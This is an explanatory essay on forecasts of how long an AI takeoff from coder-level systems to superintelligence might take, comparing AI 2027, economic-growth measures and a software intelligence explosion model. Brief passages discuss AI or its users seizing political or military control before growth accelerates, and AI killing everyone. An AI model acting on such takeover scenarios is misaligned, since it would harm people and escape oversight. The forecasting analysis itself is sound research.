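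ASI is harder to define because no single quantity corresponds to research taste across 95% of remote jobs. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI to be 14.7 SDs above the median at bookkeeping, where even the best person may not be much more useful than a competent one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model translates ability in AI research into general ability only "very roughly". The date when a simulation reaches ASI therefore depends on a guess about how much further an AI that does research has to improve before it leads in nearly everything else.

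### From coder to superintelligence

AI 2027 begins its forecast with a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers alone would take to reach each later step, then simulated how much AI would speed up that work. Their median dates are July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), November 2027 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and April 2028 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The time from SC to ASI is therefore 13 months, given in the headline as about one year. The 80% interval for ASI starts in June 2027, three months after the SC.

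Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the same definitions but expected slower progress. Their median from SC to SAR was about half a year, compared with about four months for Kokotajlo and Lifland. From SAR to SIAR they expected one year, about three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Only three or four of them took part, so their answers are weak evidence of what forecasters in general would say.

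The December model gives a longer takeoff. With Lifland's parameters, 26% of simulations go from AC to ASI in under a year and 43% in under three years, according to the AI Futures Project. The summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a median of five years. In his own forecast, Lifland raised the two probabilities to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thinks this automation could bring about ASI within three years even if software improvements alone did not.

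| Forecast | Interval | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | SC to ASI | Just under 50% | Not stated | About 1 year |
| December 2025 model, Lifland's parameters | AC to ASI | 26% | 43% | 5 years |
| Lifland's own view | AC to ASI | 30% | 60% | 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's own view | AC to ASI | Not stated | Not stated | 1.5 years |

Much of the difference between the two models comes from how quickly research taste improves in each. Better taste leads to better software, which leads to AI with better taste. Lifland told AXRP that whether this loop speeds up depends on two quantities. The first, m, is the number of orders of magnitude by which better taste increases research effort when software becomes ten times as efficient. The second, β, is the number of orders of magnitude by which accumulated research must grow to make software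 ten times as efficient. If m is greater than β, each improvement increases research effort by more than the next one requires, and progress accelerates even without more chips.

The AI Futures Project measures the strength of the loop by comparing how long successive doublings in the speed of AI-driven research take. Each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median values, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In the April model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model, the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Many of the runs where they slow down still reach ASI, because compute keeps growing and AI also helps with coding.

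Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when takeoff would start, and he moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has since corrected an omission that made takeoff too fast. The model had applied each algorithmic improvement immediately, without allowing for the time a company needs to train a new AI with it. Adding this delay slows takeoff somewhat and makes very short takeoffs less likely. One of the update's three forecasters suspects that there are more such delays, and gives a 25% chance that they would make the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months.

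The length of takeoff in the model also depends on when takeoff begins. A user commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* changed a setting that was supposed to affect mainly when AC arrives, and found that the time from AC to ASI rose from 2.7 years to over four. One of the model's developers replied that a later takeoff probably happens while the supply of compute is growing more slowly. To test this, the developer delayed AC in another way. AC arrived in December 2039, compared with January 2040 under the user's change, and both runs took four years and two months to get from AC to ASI.

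Subtracting one median date from another can greatly overstate the time between two milestones. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives median dates of about 2032 for AC, 2035 for TED-AI and 2036 for superintelligence. Subtracting these dates gives three years from AC to TED-AI and four from AC to superintelligence, but his median estimates for those durations are about 1.25 years and two years. He explains that both the date of AC and the time that follows have long tails of slow outcomes.

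Suppose, for example, that AC is equally likely to arrive in 2, 6 or 30 years, and that the takeoff after it is equally likely to last 1, 2 or 10 years, whatever the date of AC. The median takeoff lasts two years. The median of the nine possible arrival times for ASI is 12 years from now, six years after the median date of AC. Subtracting one median date from the other therefore gives a takeoff three times as long as the median takeoff.

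### A lead over large organisations

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets an endpoint at which AI outperforms large groups of people instead of individuals. Its ASI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do the work at least about ten times as fast, in virtually all areas of human activity. The human group is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field.

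The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, so without a fixed date the human standard would keep rising. With good enough tools, the group could even build an ASI and let it solve the problem. The authors considered a different endpoint, at which an AI working alone does as well as the same AI working with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it might come much later if people could keep improving their performance with the help of AI.

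Their start point is also lower than TED-AI. They define AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they place an AI that matches experts in all areas between AGI and ASI. A takeoff measured from their AGI to their ASI would therefore include the progress from median to expert ability, which a takeoff measured from TED-AI leaves out.

It is unclear whether an AI would reach this endpoint before or after the AI Futures Project's ASI. A single system may consist of millions of copies, so it could outperform an organisation through numbers and speed alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a leading company in 2027 could run the equivalent of 50,000 SARs, each working 30 times as fast as the best human researcher. They would do 1.5 million researcher-years of work in a year, while 50,000 human experts would do 500,000 in a decade. On quantity alone,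 the SARs would match the experts' decade of work in about four months, although none of them would have better judgement than the best human.

That calculation covers only AI research and assumes that the work divides easily among many copies, without long waits for experiments. If that held in other fields, AIs at the level of top experts could meet Google DeepMind's definition before any of them had the doubled lead. But some problems depend on one very good idea, which a smarter expert may find even when a large number of less capable experts would not. For those problems, an AI might need a large individual lead before it could reliably beat the organisation.

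Genewein and colleagues do not estimate how long it would take to get from AGI to ASI, and they think the speed of AI progress cannot yet be forecast reliably. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold each year, but they do not say how many orders of magnitude separate AGI from ASI, so the duration cannot be calculated from the growth rate alone.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The best-known survey on the question, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), did not specify the size of the lead. In 2012 and 2013, 170 experts answered it. They were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within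 30 years after that.

The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for 30 years, and the means were 19% and 62%. Answers varied widely between groups.

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
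| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

A reader can estimate the median duration, which the survey did not ask for, from the two probabilities. If the chance of superintelligence rose by an equal amount each year between year 2 and year 30, it would reach 50% after about 19 years. A lognormal curve, which puts more of the probability in the earlier years, gives about 12 years. The most-cited authors gave a median answer of a 50% chance within 30 years, so no estimate is needed for them. The largest group was also the most optimistic, and its members had attended conferences on building general AI, so the overall figures probably overstate the field's confidence.

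Lifland's median of two years from AC to ASI is far shorter than any of these. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, while ASI requires a lead in 95% of remote jobs. The survey's endpoint should therefore be easier to reach, unless respondents took "greatly surpasses" to mean more than the doubled gap, so the endpoint is unlikely to explain the difference. The start point may explain part of it, because an AI could equal typical workers in most professions before it could replace the best programmers at an AI company. The respondents also gave their answers roughly ten years before AI began to do a substantial share of AI research, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040.

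## Durations that end at a rate of economic growth

Some researchers judge takeoff by economic growth because statistical agencies already measure output, while nobody has an established way to measure an AI's lead over the best people in every job. They use gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual economic output, which has recently grown by about 3% a year. Forecasters who use growth as an endpoint choose a much higher rate and state it as a percentage or as the time output takes to double.

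### Growth rates and doubling times

If output grows at a steady annual rate g, then

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g).

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Recent growth of GWP |
| 5% | 14 years | Start point of Davidson's growth-based measures |
| 19% | 4 years | First doubling in Christiano's test |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Threshold for explosive growth |
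| 100% | 1 year | Second doubling in Christiano's test |

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as real GWP exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Because they compare output with its previous peak, a rapid rebound to that peak after a disaster does not count. The threshold of 30% growth is about ten times the usual growth rate of rich economies and lies between the two rates in Christiano's test. An economy growing at 19% a year would therefore double in four years without growing explosively.

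Some authors use continuously compounded rates, for which the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g. At a continuous rate of 30%, output doubles in 2.3 years and grows by 35% in a year. Continuous and annual rates hardly differ at 3%, but at a continuous rate of 100%, output grows by 172% in a year.

Davidson rejected defining takeoff as the time from 5% growth to 30%, but his simulations give a rough idea of how long that would take. The table shows the median doubling time of gross world product (GWP) at several dates before AI can automate every cognitive task.

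| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of GWP | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

Interpolating between these figures puts growth at 5% about eight years before full automation and at 30% a little over two years before it. The rejected measure would therefore give a takeoff of about six years, twice as long as Davidson's headline duration. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because his model allows no time for companies to deploy AI.

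### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The test has a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't estimate how long takeoff will last. But Christiano guessed that years, rather than months or decades, would separate AI that could bring about 50% growth from AI that could bring about 100% growth.

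Paul Christiano argued that developers will build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson replies that this makes takeoff continuous but not necessarily slow, because the slightly worse AI could arrive a year before the incredibly intelligent one or only a second before it.

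A takeoff can count as slow even if nearly all the growth comes at the end. An economy that grows by 3% a year for three years and by 83% in the fourth has doubled in four years. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a smoother example, in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and AI output triples every year. The table shows this example with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
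|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 2% |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 20% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 50% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. So this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though annual growth rises from 7% to 100% in three years. If AI output instead quadrupled every year, total output would rise by only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

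When Davidson applied the test to his simulations, a four-year doubling finished before a one-year doubling began in 74% of runs in his main analysis, which has a median takeoff of about three years. The share fell to 49% when he assumed that AGI needs far less training compute. A "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense and a three-year takeoff in Davidson's are therefore often the same scenario. Fewer runs passed the eight-year test, with 47% in the main analysis and 32% in the other.

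Davidson also compares each doubling time with the next. He calls takeoff fast if a doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the one before it, and slow if it takes at least half as long. By his figures, no doubling of world output since 1100 has been three times as fast as the previous one. His best guess is that AI will cause a couple of doublings that are three or four times as fast as the one before, and that growth will then accelerate more gradually.

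### How automation raises output

To convert a share of automated tasks into economic growth, a forecaster needs a model of how tasks combine to produce output. Davidson uses the same formulas for the economy as for research, so automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive an upper limit of this kind from a standard production function. Let f be the share of tasks that people still do, and let ρ be a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. More negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. With unlimited AI labour, only the human tasks constrain output. Spreading a fixed amount of human labour I over them gives

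output = [f × (I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = I × (1/f)^(1 − 1/ρ).

Davidson's upper limit is the same formula with f = 1 − x. His best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The table's last column shows what growth would be if the whole gain arrived evenly over five years.

| Tasks automated | Lower limit, 1/(1 − x) | Upper limit, 1/(1 − x)³ | Annual growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 5% to 14% |
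| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 15% to 52% |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 32% to 130% |

The growth rate depends on how quickly tasks are automated as well as how many. Davidson considers the objection that machines have already taken over more than 70% of the tasks people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. He answers that the pace was much slower. Automating 90% of tasks might raise output tenfold, which is less than 1% a year over 300 years but about 26% a year over ten.

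The upper limits are also very sensitive to ρ. With 90% of tasks automated, output could rise at most a thousandfold if ρ is −0.5, a hundredfold if it is −1, and 32-fold if it is −2. Erdil and Besiroglu consider values from −1.2 to −0.14 plausible, but they take this range from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, and bottlenecks between individual tasks could be tighter.

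Physical capital, such as machines and buildings, also limits output. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs would raise GDP only about sixfold if the amount of capital stayed the same. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* puts the limit at about fourfold. Under either estimate, the economy could not reach the largest gains in the table until investment had added more capital. Growth would average at least 30% a year only if a sixfold gain took no more than about seven years, or a fourfold gain no more than about five.

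Davidson guesses that the same unlimited AGIs could speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold. AI capabilities could therefore advance very quickly while the need to construct factories and buildings still limited output.

### Growth at a given level of automation

A simplified version of Davidson's model links automation directly to growth. It leaves out the bottlenecks between tasks and assumes that cognitive labour receives half of all income. AI then contributes

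0.5 × share of tasks automated × growth rate of effective compute

to economic growth. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, AI adds 10 percentage points when it has automated 20% of tasks and 30 points when it has automated 60%. With ordinary growth of 3%, the economy would reach 5% when AI had automated only 4% of tasks. This helps explain why timing takeoff from 5% to 30% growth gives a longer duration than Davidson's main measure. The count starts well before AI can automate 20% of tasks, though it also stops before AI can automate all of them.

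Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report similar figures from GATE, a model of AI and the economy developed at the research organisation Epoch AI. With its default settings, growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. They then added three obstacles:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
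- Investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks.

With all three in place, growth is 12% a year at 40% automation and becomes explosive only around full automation. At a steady 12%, output takes about six years to double, so even 40% automation would not be enough for a four-year doubling.

This links the two scales only weakly. GATE's default settings imply growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Its developers intended GATE to provide qualitative insight, not precise predictions.

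GATE is also poorly suited to testing whether superintelligence could arrive without explosive growth. In the model, software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than about 1,000% a year. GATE therefore cannot produce the kind of takeoff that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, in which AI research accelerates inside one company while the rest of the economy changes little.

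### The dispute over GDP as a measure

GDP is easy to measure, and Davidson thinks it reflects real effects of AI because it tends to rise with military power, technological progress and civilisation's total productive capacity. Without advanced AI or a breakthrough of similar importance, he expects growth to stay steady or slow. If growth accelerated sharply and no other cause was apparent, he would attribute nearly all the acceleration to AI.

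Some years before he worked on AI 2027, Kokotajlo argued against using GDP to measure AI takeoff. He thinks policy should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could easily come before growth accelerates. To speed up the whole economy, companies must design products, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI, or a group of people using one, might need less time to gain political or military control. Rival powers might also keep their best systems secret and use them for strategic purposes instead of selling them.

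Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not begin its steep rise until the 19th century. A commenter objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this made the example weaker evidence for his view. The objection does not affect his main argument, which depends on the different times needed to take power and to transform an economy.

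Kokotajlo also described cases that he thinks Christiano's test misclassifies. In one, companies take years to deploy new technology, so growth jumps from 3% to 300% after a long period of visible progress in AI. This takeoff would count as fast, even though governments had plenty of warning. In another, a government suddenly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI could outmanoeuvre its opponents within months but be too expensive to transform the economy. Output might then double over four years before it doubled in one, so the takeoff would count as slow.

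Kokotajlo would instead call takeoff slow to the extent that smaller failures give warning before catastrophic ones, many different AI systems and developers exist, people are alarmed about AI, and the world has already changed a great deal. These conditions are closer to what policymakers care about, but he admits that they lack precise criteria, so no one could use them to calculate a duration.

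GDP has another weakness as a measure of very advanced AI. If AI made half the things people buy a million times cheaper and the other half no cheaper, measured output would be nearly the same as if the first half had become only a thousand times cheaper. Ordinary GDP might also miss goods and services that AIs produce for one another, so Davidson distinguishes it from an "AI-inclusive GDP" that counts the incomes and consumption of AIs.

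### What could block explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth and examine nine against it. One argument for it is that automation could raise output by a large factor within a few years. Another is that an economy whose workers are AIs can reinvest its output in more workers, who also produce better technology. They estimate that doubling the input to research raises productivity by 0.32 doublings. Growth would then accelerate as long as doubling the stock of capital, including AI workers, directly produced at least 0.68 doublings of output.

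The figure of 0.32 comes from the American economy, where growth has been fairly steady and humans have done the research, so it may not hold during an AI takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves measuring the return to research outside steady growth to future work.

The remaining argument needs no technological progress at all, only AI workers cheap enough for the economy to multiply them quickly. In a simple model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

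cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that the economy reinvests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that computing hardware matching a human brain would cost about $15,000, so an economy that reinvested 20% of its output would reach the threshold. At a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything. But they expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would remove a tenfold difference in roughly eight years.

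Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the most serious obstacles to explosive growth, but they think it is unlikely to prevent it. Governments could restrict large training runs, stop developers from using copyrighted data, or require that humans, rather than AI, do certain work in courts and hospitals. But countries would have strong economic and military reasons to use AI, and better algorithms would make restrictions on training harder to enforce. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out anyway.

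By their own formula, people would have to keep a very large share of tasks to prevent a large gain in output. If people kept 25% of all tasks and ρ were −1, output could still rise 16-fold. However, that figure assumes unlimited AI labour, and a large gain spread over several decades would not produce 30% growth in any year.

Other possible obstacles include shortages of land and energy, a preference for goods and services made by people, and difficulty in getting AI systems to do what their users want. Erdil and Besiroglu find that many arguments based on such obstacles leave out how much growth would still be possible. A shortage of energy, for example, might rule out 100% growth but not 30%. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it relies on growth models used far outside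 the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### Growth before, after or without superintelligence

Explosive growth could come before superintelligence because it requires a lot of labour, which need not be superhuman. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, each AI worker is only as productive as an average American worker. In Davidson's simulations and under GATE's default settings, growth reaches 30% before AI can do every task. If companies deploy AI about as fast as it improves, growth could therefore reach the threshold while AI is still worse than human professionals in many jobs.

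The economy could also reach that growth rate after superintelligence arrives. If companies need a year or two to reorganise their work around a new system, the ASI that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect 13 months after the superhuman coder would arrive before most of the economic effects of the AIs that led to it. Davidson expects deployment to delay AI's impact so much that AI might become capable of killing everyone before it added $10 trillion a year to GDP. He also thinks superhuman AI could then remove many of the delays, so most of its impact would come suddenly.

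Superintelligence might never lead to explosive growth if governments restricted its use or if physical capital remained scarce. In the "Take-Off" scenario of the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI advances rapidly but economic growth is only "substantial". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI kills everyone, in which case the statistics would never show a takeoff. A forecast that growth will stay below 30% until 2050 is therefore compatible with a forecast of superintelligence in 2030, unless the forecasters agree on how soon superintelligence would transform the economy.

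## Results stated in effective compute or years of progress

Other forecasters track the technology itself. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much AI progress will happen in a fixed period, rather than the usual question of how long a given amount of progress will take. They estimate a probability of about 60% that at least three years of progress will happen within one year, and about 20% that at least ten years of progress will.

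Davidson and Houlden's forecast has a start point but no endpoint. In the notation used earlier, other forecasters choose the thresholds a and b and calculate the duration D, whereas Davidson and Houlden choose D and calculate how far x rises. To get a duration, a reader has to pick an amount of progress and calculate how long the model takes to produce it.

The scenario begins when a company deploys ASARA, AI that can replace each of the company's human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. After that, the company's compute stays constant and only its software improves. The scenario also assumes that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. A "software intelligence explosion" is a period of rapid progress caused by AI improving AI software in this way.

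### The model

Three equations describe the loop:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is cognitive labour and C is the compute available for experiments. The constants a, b, c and d (the d in the last equation) only set the initial speed. A value of λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and a higher β means that improvements become harder to find as software gets better. This β is not the same quantity as the β in the AI Futures Project's model. The exponent α measures how much research depends on labour as opposed to compute. In the last equation, better software supplies more labour, which feeds back into research.

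Substituting the second and third equations into the first makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λα−β). Davidson and Houlden define p = λα and r = λα/β, which gives

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

The number r is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The value of p affects how quickly the pace changes.

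If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. The model therefore includes a ceiling, and r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden concede that this rule could easily be wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse long before software nears its limits or stay high until the last order of magnitude.

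| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Each simulation draws the first three inputs from log-uniform distributions and the last from a uniform distribution. In a log-uniform distribution, ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely, so the chance that r starts above 1 is ln 3.6 ÷ ln 9, or 58%.

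### Where the inputs come from

The initial speed-up is the pace of software progress just after ASARA arrives, divided by the pace in 2020–2024. Davidson and Houlden surveyed AI researchers, whose answers implied speed-ups of 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. A simple economic calculation with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below all of these estimates, partly because weaker AI will already have found the easiest improvements.

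They started their estimate of r from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then adjusted the estimate five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after training | 4 |
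| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer develop algorithms for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Software will be closer to its limits when ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

The result is only slightly above 1, so whether progress accelerates depends on judgements about these adjustments. For example, leaving out the adjustment for improvements after training would reduce the result to about 0.8, and progress would slow down from the start.

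To estimate the ceiling, they assume that training ASARA takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, while a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. This suggests that software could improve by 4 OOMs before it matched the efficiency of human learning, or 2 to 6 OOMs with some allowance for error. They add another 4 to 10 OOMs because even human learning is far from optimal. For example, people spend little of their lives studying what they need for their work, and brains have to fit inside skulls. The total of 6 to 16 OOMs involves "a fair amount of guesswork". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the distance to the ceiling at about 12 OOMs, also with wide uncertainty.

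### The first doublings by hand

In the units of the model, software had recently been doubling every three months. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after ASARA takes three eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. The second takes

11.4 × 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 11.4 × 0.966 = 11.0 days.

How fast r falls depends on the distance to the ceiling, which is 11 years of AI progress at the median. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent progress, so software alone would need 22 years at its old pace to cover that distance, which is 88 doublings. Each doubling therefore lowers r by 1.2 ÷ 88, or about 0.014. One year of overall progress is 88 ÷ 11, or eight, doublings.

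| Doubling | r at its start | Days it takes | Days since ASARA | Years of progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.200 | 11.4 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 2nd | 1.186 | 11.0 | 22 | 0.3 |
| 3rd | 1.173 | 10.7 | 33 | 0.4 |
| 4th | 1.159 | 10.3 | 43 | 0.5 |
| 16th | 0.995 | 8.6 | 153 | 2.0 |
| 24th | 0.886 | 9.4 | 224 | 3.0 |
| 35th | 0.736 | 15.8 | 357 | 4.4 |

The acceleration is mild. The 16th doubling is the fastest, taking only a quarter less time than the first, and progress slows after that. With these inputs, three years of progress take about seven months in the model, and six years of progress take about 26 months.

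The fall in r makes a large difference later on. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take 3.4% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months. The initial speed-up matters from the first day because it divides every interval in the table by the same factor. With a speed-up of 2 instead of 8, the first year would contain only about nine doublings, or 1.1 years of progress.

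### What the simulations give

Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants of the model. In one, the company has to use part of each software improvement to shorten its training runs, so that retraining does not delay progress. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually during the years before ASARA, and r and the distance to the ceiling both start higher.

| Version | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
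|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual boost | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

They round the main results to one significant figure and say that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They do conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. In their rough comparison, the model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

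A much simpler calculation, which assumes that software progress keeps its initial speed without accelerating or reaching a ceiling, nearly reproduces the one-year results. Because software accounts for only half of ordinary progress, fitting three years of progress into one would take a 6-fold software speed-up, and fitting ten would take a 20-fold speed-up. Under the log-uniform range from 2 to 32, the chances of such speed-ups are 60% and 17%, compared with 57% and 18% in the full model. The one-year probabilities therefore depend mainly on the estimate of the initial speed-up. The feedback loop has little effect on them because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or reach the ceiling.

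The loop matters more for the shorter window. At a constant speed, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be 21% instead of 41%, and ten years would be impossible.

### What a year of progress contains

A "year of progress" is the advance AI made in a typical recent year, when both compute and software were improving. Three years of progress is roughly the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A company needs six years' worth of software progress to produce a step of that size from software alone.

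The hand calculation counts doublings of software, which Davidson and Houlden measure in parallel labour rather than effective compute. By this measure, software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Training efficiency, the more familiar measure, is the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency had been doubling every six months. They started from Epoch AI's estimate of eight or nine months for the main training run and added later improvements such as fine-tuning.

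Software as Davidson and Houlden define it doubles twice as fast as training efficiency, because more efficient training gives a company smarter AIs as well as more of them. They treat one doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to 2 doublings of parallel labour, while small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Their 24 doublings of software therefore correspond to a gain in training efficiency of about 4,000-fold, rather than the 17-million-fold increase they would represent if they were doublings of effective compute.

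The amount of effective compute in a year of progress is also uncertain. Davidson and colleagues explain that the usual figure of tenfold growth a year comes from multiplying 4.2-fold growth in compute by threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which gives 12.6, and rounding down. But their model assumes that training efficiency doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, and 4.2 × 4 is about 17. The model's assumptions therefore imply about 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, while the paper's conversion uses one.

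In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt puts growth in effective compute at about 15-fold a year, close to the higher figure. His median forecast for the first year after AI fully automates AI research is 6 OOMs, or five years of progress. At tenfold growth a year, the same 6 OOMs would equal six years of progress.

| Unit | Recent growth per year | Size of "three years of progress" |
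|---|---|---|
| Software, in parallel labour | 16-fold | 7.2 OOMs |
| Training efficiency | 4-fold | 3.6 OOMs |
| Effective compute, at the paper's rate | 10-fold | 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute, at Greenblatt's rate | 15-fold | 3.5 OOMs |

The first two rows count six years of growth, because software has to make up for compute that no longer grows.

The model does not estimate how much AI's abilities improve with a given number of orders of magnitude of effective compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

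### Newer estimates of the pace

One way to avoid assumptions about compute is to measure progress from test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models, so they placed every model and every benchmark on a single scale with the formula

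score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was roughly a straight line, even though the formula uses no information about dates or compute. This gives some support to treating a year of progress as a stable unit, at least for the period studied. But a single scale hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

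Ho and colleagues also estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier work found. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of such estimates, finds that the efficiency of the main training run improves several-fold a year. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows about 25-fold, or 1.4 OOMs a year. Three years of progress would then be 4.2 OOMs, compared with 3 in the paper's conversion.

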